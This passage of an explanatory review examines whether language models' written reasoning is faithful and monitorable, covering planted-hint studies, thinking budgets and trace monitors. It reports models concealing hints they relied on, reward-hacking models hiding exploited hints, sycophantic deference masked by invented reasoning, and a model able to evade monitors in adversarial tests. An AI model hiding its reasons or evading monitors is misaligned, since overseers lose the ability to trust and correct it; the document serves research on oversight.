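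On HiToM, a test of theory of mind, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort level and 69.3% at its highest. Effort made little difference to its scores on the two other theory-of-mind tests, which involve fewer levels of nested belief. The effect of effort depended on the kind of question, but this may be because harder questions produce longer traces, which are more likely to reach a length limit.

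When the researchers removed the multiple-choice options from HiToM, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 48.1% to 62.9% for Qwen3-8B with thinking, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% for Qwen3-8B without thinking. The researchers argue that thinking models search for ways to justify the listed options instead of working through the story. If so, the options are a surface cue that misleads the model mainly when it thinks. But removing the options could also have raised accuracy by shortening the traces, if the output limit was tight.

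*When More Thinking Hurts* tracked individual answers as the budget grew and found that extended reasoning was often associated with models abandoning correct answers. This began at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. At a budget between the two, a model could be getting more easy problems wrong while still getting more hard ones right, and its average accuracy might barely change.

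*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports the same pattern on text-only tests and tests with images. Models often reached the right answer, kept writing and then abandoned it. These errors came more often from faulty logic or from reinterpreting an image than from arithmetic. Shorter traces did not reduce these errors, so a smaller budget would not necessarily protect the questions at risk.

The paper also reports large gains from stopping at the best point in each trace. But if the researchers choose that point after seeing the right answer, lucky guesses would inflate the gains, because a model that guesses among four options at several stopping points will often be right at one of them.

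A study of abandoned correct answers also has to count the wrong answers that became right, and compare both counts with repeat runs at the same budget, to show that the budget changes which questions are affected. As noted earlier, most questions lost at a larger budget were lost by only one model. This could mean that each model has its own vulnerable questions, or that many of the losses were random.

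## How far can the written reasoning be trusted?

A reasoning trace often leaves out the cue that changed the answer, and longer traces do not reliably mention it more often. A trace can also include considerations that had no effect on the answer. A reader who wants to know why a model gave its answer therefore has to check both whether the trace omits the cue and whether the considerations it includes determined the answer.

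### Mentioning a cue and relying on it

A model might answer that the Danube is longer than the Volga only when the user has said so. Its trace might explain that the user seems sure and is probably right. It might instead ignore the user's opinion and give a wrong length for the Volga, or politely mention the opinion but still base the answer on that wrong length.

The opinion decided the answer in all three cases, but it appears as the reason only in the trace that openly defers to the user. A *faithful trace* contains the considerations that determined the answer, so the two traces with the wrong length are unfaithful. One of them politely mentions the opinion, so a search for the word "user" would wrongly count it as faithful.

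The text alone cannot settle which considerations were decisive, so tests of faithfulness also use paired items.

### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer credited to an authority. These features shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned the features.

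Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to reasoning models. By Young's account, they planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. One was a statement that the model had given a certain answer before, and another was a piece of grading code. In cases where the model used the hint, its trace mentioned doing so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

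The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a lack of room does not explain why they left out the hint. But this does not show that length makes traces unfaithful, because the researchers did not set the length. Models may write more on hard questions, where a hint is also more likely to sway them. A model that openly adopts the hint can also stop early, while one that does not mention it has to construct another argument for the same answer.

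Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding correct answers in reinforcement learning made traces somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for a higher reward, their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

### Twelve open-weight models in 2026

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each kind of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong option, and a hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. The five hints that added text were influential in 10,276 of 29,880 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer.

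By this measure, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate.

In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the gap to blunter hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. We therefore cannot tell from the two experiments whether models improved between 2025 and 2026, though the newer DeepSeek model scored 15 points higher than R1 within Young's test.

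Young also scored the traces with a second method, which shows the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. A program first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. Three other models then judged only the traces without a match. The table compares the two methods. Its second column shows Young's counts divided by 5,976, the number of runs for each hint.

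| Hint | Runs in which the model switched to the hinted option | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes it | 34% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 11% | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Hidden data tags list it as the answer | 26% | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 47% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
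| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 54% | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every trace that followed the professor mentioned him, but Sonnet judged that only about half relied on his opinion. The rest are like the Danube trace, in which the model mentions the user's view and then finds another reason to agree. Someone who searched only for mentions would conclude that these models are almost always open about deferring to experts.

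The judges are themselves unreliable, though. On the data-tag hint, the phrase search and panel found fewer acknowledgments than Sonnet did. In Young's companion study, agreement between classifiers on the professor hint fell as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some traces may leave out the hint because it didn't influence the answer. Each model answered the plain version of a question only once, so a model that was guessing could switch to the hinted option by chance. If 3% of runs switched this way (an invented figure), they would make up over a quarter of the switches for the hint about an earlier conversation, but only about 6% of those for the stolen answer key. The low acknowledgment rate for the earlier conversation could therefore be partly noise.

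Final answers mention the hint much less often than traces do. A rougher keyword count found mentions in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but an answer that only names an option has little room to mention a hint. Readers whose provider hides the trace will usually see no mention of the hint.

Whether a trace acknowledges a cue also depends on the kind of cue. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. Its traces acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Traces may therefore be least likely to reveal a cue when it points to the right answer, and in those cases there is no wrong answer to prompt an investigation.

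### When a trace leaves the hint out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving a hint out of a trace does not prove the trace unfaithful. A model's computation involves many influences at once, and any readable account of it has to leave some out. They suggest that many traces labelled unfaithful are only incomplete.

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the trace that the model wrote without the hint, and $c_h$ the trace that it wrote with the hint. If $p(x, c)$ is the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a trace, then

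$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

Zaman and Srivastava measured a hint's direct and indirect effects on a model's answer when the trace did not mention the hint. For the direct effect, they added the hint to the prompt but kept the trace produced without it. For the indirect effect, they left the hint out of the prompt but pasted in the trace produced with it. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The trace carried the suggestion's influence without mentioning it, much as the copied traces did in *Thought Branches*.

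The professor's hint led the model to write certain steps, and those steps helped produce the answer, so the trace was not just added after the decision. The balance between this indirect effect and the hint's direct effect on the answer depended on the type of hint. When data tags gave away the answer, the direct effect was mostly larger, which suggests that the trace was closer to a justification for an answer already chosen.

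Given this objection, an unfaithful-looking trace may still show the steps the model followed, but a reader can't see from those steps that a professor's suggestion prompted them.

Zaman and Srivastava also report that larger "inference-time budgets" greatly increase how often models name the hint. By this they mean more attempts, not longer thinking. They drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples names the hint. If every sample names it with probability $q$, that chance is roughly

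$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

For Google's Gemma 3 4B with a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled traces revealed the hint was close to 0.9. If all questions were alike, a chance $q$ of about 13% per trace would be enough to produce this, so a reader with a single trace would still miss the hint most of the time. The authors chose more samples over longer traces because a model may stop early whatever its token limit, and forcing it to continue may produce unnatural text.

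The sampling result also depends on a weak judge. In the paper's own check, only 36% of the traces the judge flagged as naming the hint did so, and the judge missed more than two thirds of the traces that named it. Two of the paper's other tests led to the same conclusions when repeated on traces with no hint words at all, but the sampling result has no such check.

### Mentioning the right consideration

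A trace can also mention something that ought to matter without using it properly. In the car-wash experiments of *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, models mentioned the unstated condition whether or not it applied. When prompted to think step by step, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned it in 92.8% of replies. That rate appears to cover all four versions of each scenario equally, because the accuracies published with it imply the same average accuracy as the four versions do. The condition applies in every version except Removed. Even if every reply to the other three versions mentioned it, at least 71% of the replies to Removed must have done so too ((0.928 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.71).

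The paper argues that prompts help models by making them mention the condition. Its evidence is a "mediated share", the fraction of all correct answers that came from replies with a mention. Write $m$ for the mention rate, $a_1$ for accuracy in replies that mention the condition and $a_0$ for accuracy in the others. Then

$$\text{share} = \frac{m\,a_1}{m\,a_1 + (1-m)\,a_0}.$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, $m$ is 0.928, $a_1$ is 0.759 and $a_0$ is 0.182, so the share is 0.704 / (0.704 + 0.013) = 0.98. The share is high mostly because nearly every reply mentions the condition. If mentioning the condition made no difference to accuracy, $a_1$ and $a_0$ would be equal and cancel out, and the share would still be 0.93, the mention rate. The high share is therefore not strong evidence that the mention produced the correct answers.

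Claude was right 75.9% of the time when it mentioned the condition and 18.2% of the time when it did not. This 58-point gap is better evidence that mentions matter, but a crude rule would produce a similar one. Suppose a model always chose the cautious option after mentioning the condition and the other option when it did not. The cautious option is right in three of the four versions, so if mentions were spread evenly across versions, the model would be right 75% of the time with a mention and 25% without one. Such a model would often mention the right consideration but never work out whether it applied.

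The choice could also lead to the mention, since the test covers the whole reply and a reply that recommends driving will naturally mention the car. The suspected grading fault may also have distorted the accuracies, though it does not affect the floor of 0.93.

### Self-correction as a sign of good reasoning

Long traces often look careful because the model stops, doubts itself and revises. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested whether these behaviours are associated with correct answers. They collected 15,282 responses to six benchmarks from 15 small open-weight models, some of which also handle images. They used GPT-4o to label each response for nine kinds of behaviour, then calculated the *lift* for each behaviour, which is accuracy when it is present minus accuracy when it is absent.

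The table gives their results for four behaviours. The ranges cover the six benchmarks, and the pooled lift is for text-only models. The last column compares eight traces from Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, for each of 250 mathematics questions, so question difficulty can't explain the difference.

| Behaviour | Share of responses, thinking models | Share of responses, comparison models | Pooled lift | Lift within the same question |
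|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 points | +26.7 points |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Confidence that matches the reasoning | About the same in both | About the same in both | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning of thinking models contains more of the behaviours that predict correctness least. This is convincing for expressions of doubt, which became far more common and did not predict correctness among answers to the same question, but less so for self-correction. On the same question, Qwen3-4B was right 27 percentage points more often when it corrected itself, almost as large an advantage as for well-matched confidence. Pooling answers across questions probably hides some of this advantage, since models correct themselves more on hard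 questions.

Self-correction seems to matter most after something has gone wrong. Among responses in which GPT-4o found at least one fault, those with self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often. Self-correction was a weaker sign of a right answer in larger models. In a family of image-reading models, the accuracy gain associated with it fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion, although the largest thinking model corrected itself in 61.3% of its responses.

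The large lift for confidence is suspect because GPT-4o saw the right answer before labelling. A judge that knows an answer is right may be more likely to call a confident trace well founded, which would produce a lift even if the reasoning were no better. The researchers checked 120 text responses by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of the labels. This shows the labels are reproducible, but knowing the answer could sway people in the same way.

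Self-correction might or might not protect a model from planted cues. The study did not test this, because none of its six benchmarks contained any. Revision can also introduce errors. In the two-games question, Claude Opus 4 kept revising until it had replaced the right answer with 26.

### Does more thinking make a trace easier to monitor?

Developers use monitors, people or programs that read traces, to catch a model doing something it should not. *Monitorability* is how well this works. It requires less than faithfulness, because a trace can omit a lot and still reveal the behaviour the monitor is looking for. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that traces can be very informative for this purpose even when they are unfaithful.

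*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) splits monitorability into *legibility*, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage*, whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored highly on this measure when tested on difficult benchmarks. The measure covers ordinary use and is not meant to show what happens when a model tries to evade the monitor.

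More thinking could improve one of these qualities while worsening the other. A longer trace has more room to include the cue, which would improve coverage, but a monitor then has to find one relevant line among thousands of tokens.

There is little evidence on whether the length of a trace affects how often a model acknowledges hints. Young found no consistent relationship between the two across the 12 models. GPT-OSS-120B had a median trace of 951 tokens and acknowledged hints 84.9% of the time, while OLMo-3-7B-Think had a median of 3,818 tokens and acknowledged them 56.9% of the time, but the models differ in much more than length. Young's panel of judges also saw only 4,000 characters of each trace, or about 1,000 tokens. If Sonnet worked from the same shortened text, it could not have seen an acknowledgment that came late in a long trace.

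In the car-wash sweep, each model's rate of mentioning the condition stayed within two points across budgets, but the larger budgets may have produced little extra thinking. Zaman and Srivastava cite Chua and Evans's finding that reasoning models name planted hints more often than other models do. Reasoning models are also trained differently, so their longer traces may not be the reason.

The newest evidence from frontier models comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Its model card reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models. The card also describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a passage quoted by The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Because the gap appears at most lengths, a change in output length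 alone is unlikely to explain it.

In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show how often Astra's traces mislead in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and reports that it is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

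Training may affect monitorability more than the thinking budget does. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards traces for keeping information about the model's output, without specifying which behaviour a monitor will later look for. On three benchmarks, monitors that read the resulting traces better predicted safety-relevant behaviour. If that holds for larger models, a short trace from a model trained this way could be easier to monitor than a long trace from one that wasn't.

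### Three kinds of trace

A trace that names the cue shows that the model took it into account in some way, but not that the model followed it. The reader also needs to know whether the trace gives the cue as a reason for the answer or reaches the answer by other steps. If those other steps are wrong but still lead to the cue's answer, the cue probably had more influence than the trace shows. Feng and colleagues found this kind of faulty justification in many sycophantic answers. The style of the traces was little help, because those written with and without the suggestion were nearly identical in length, vocabulary and tone.

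A trace that omits the cue makes the cue's influence less likely but does not rule it out. In Young's data, the hint changed the answer in 34% of runs, and in 3,115 of those the trace did not acknowledge it. The hint did not change the answer in another 19,604 runs. Even if none of the traces from those 19,604 runs mentioned the hint, it had changed the answer in 14% of all runs whose traces left it out, or 8% by the more generous scoring method. The percentage would be higher for a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which admitted only a quarter of the hints it used, if hints changed its answers as often.

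A reader can infer almost nothing from a trace's length about whether a cue mattered. Chen and colleagues found longer traces where the model had concealed a hint, while Young found no pattern across models. A trace may be long because the question is hard, the model started badly or the prompt is distracting. Repeated expressions of doubt are no reason to trust a trace more, and a correction is a reason only if the reader can check that the new step is better than the old one. To find out whether a cue mattered, a reader can remove it from the prompt and ask again several times, which works even when the provider hides the trace.
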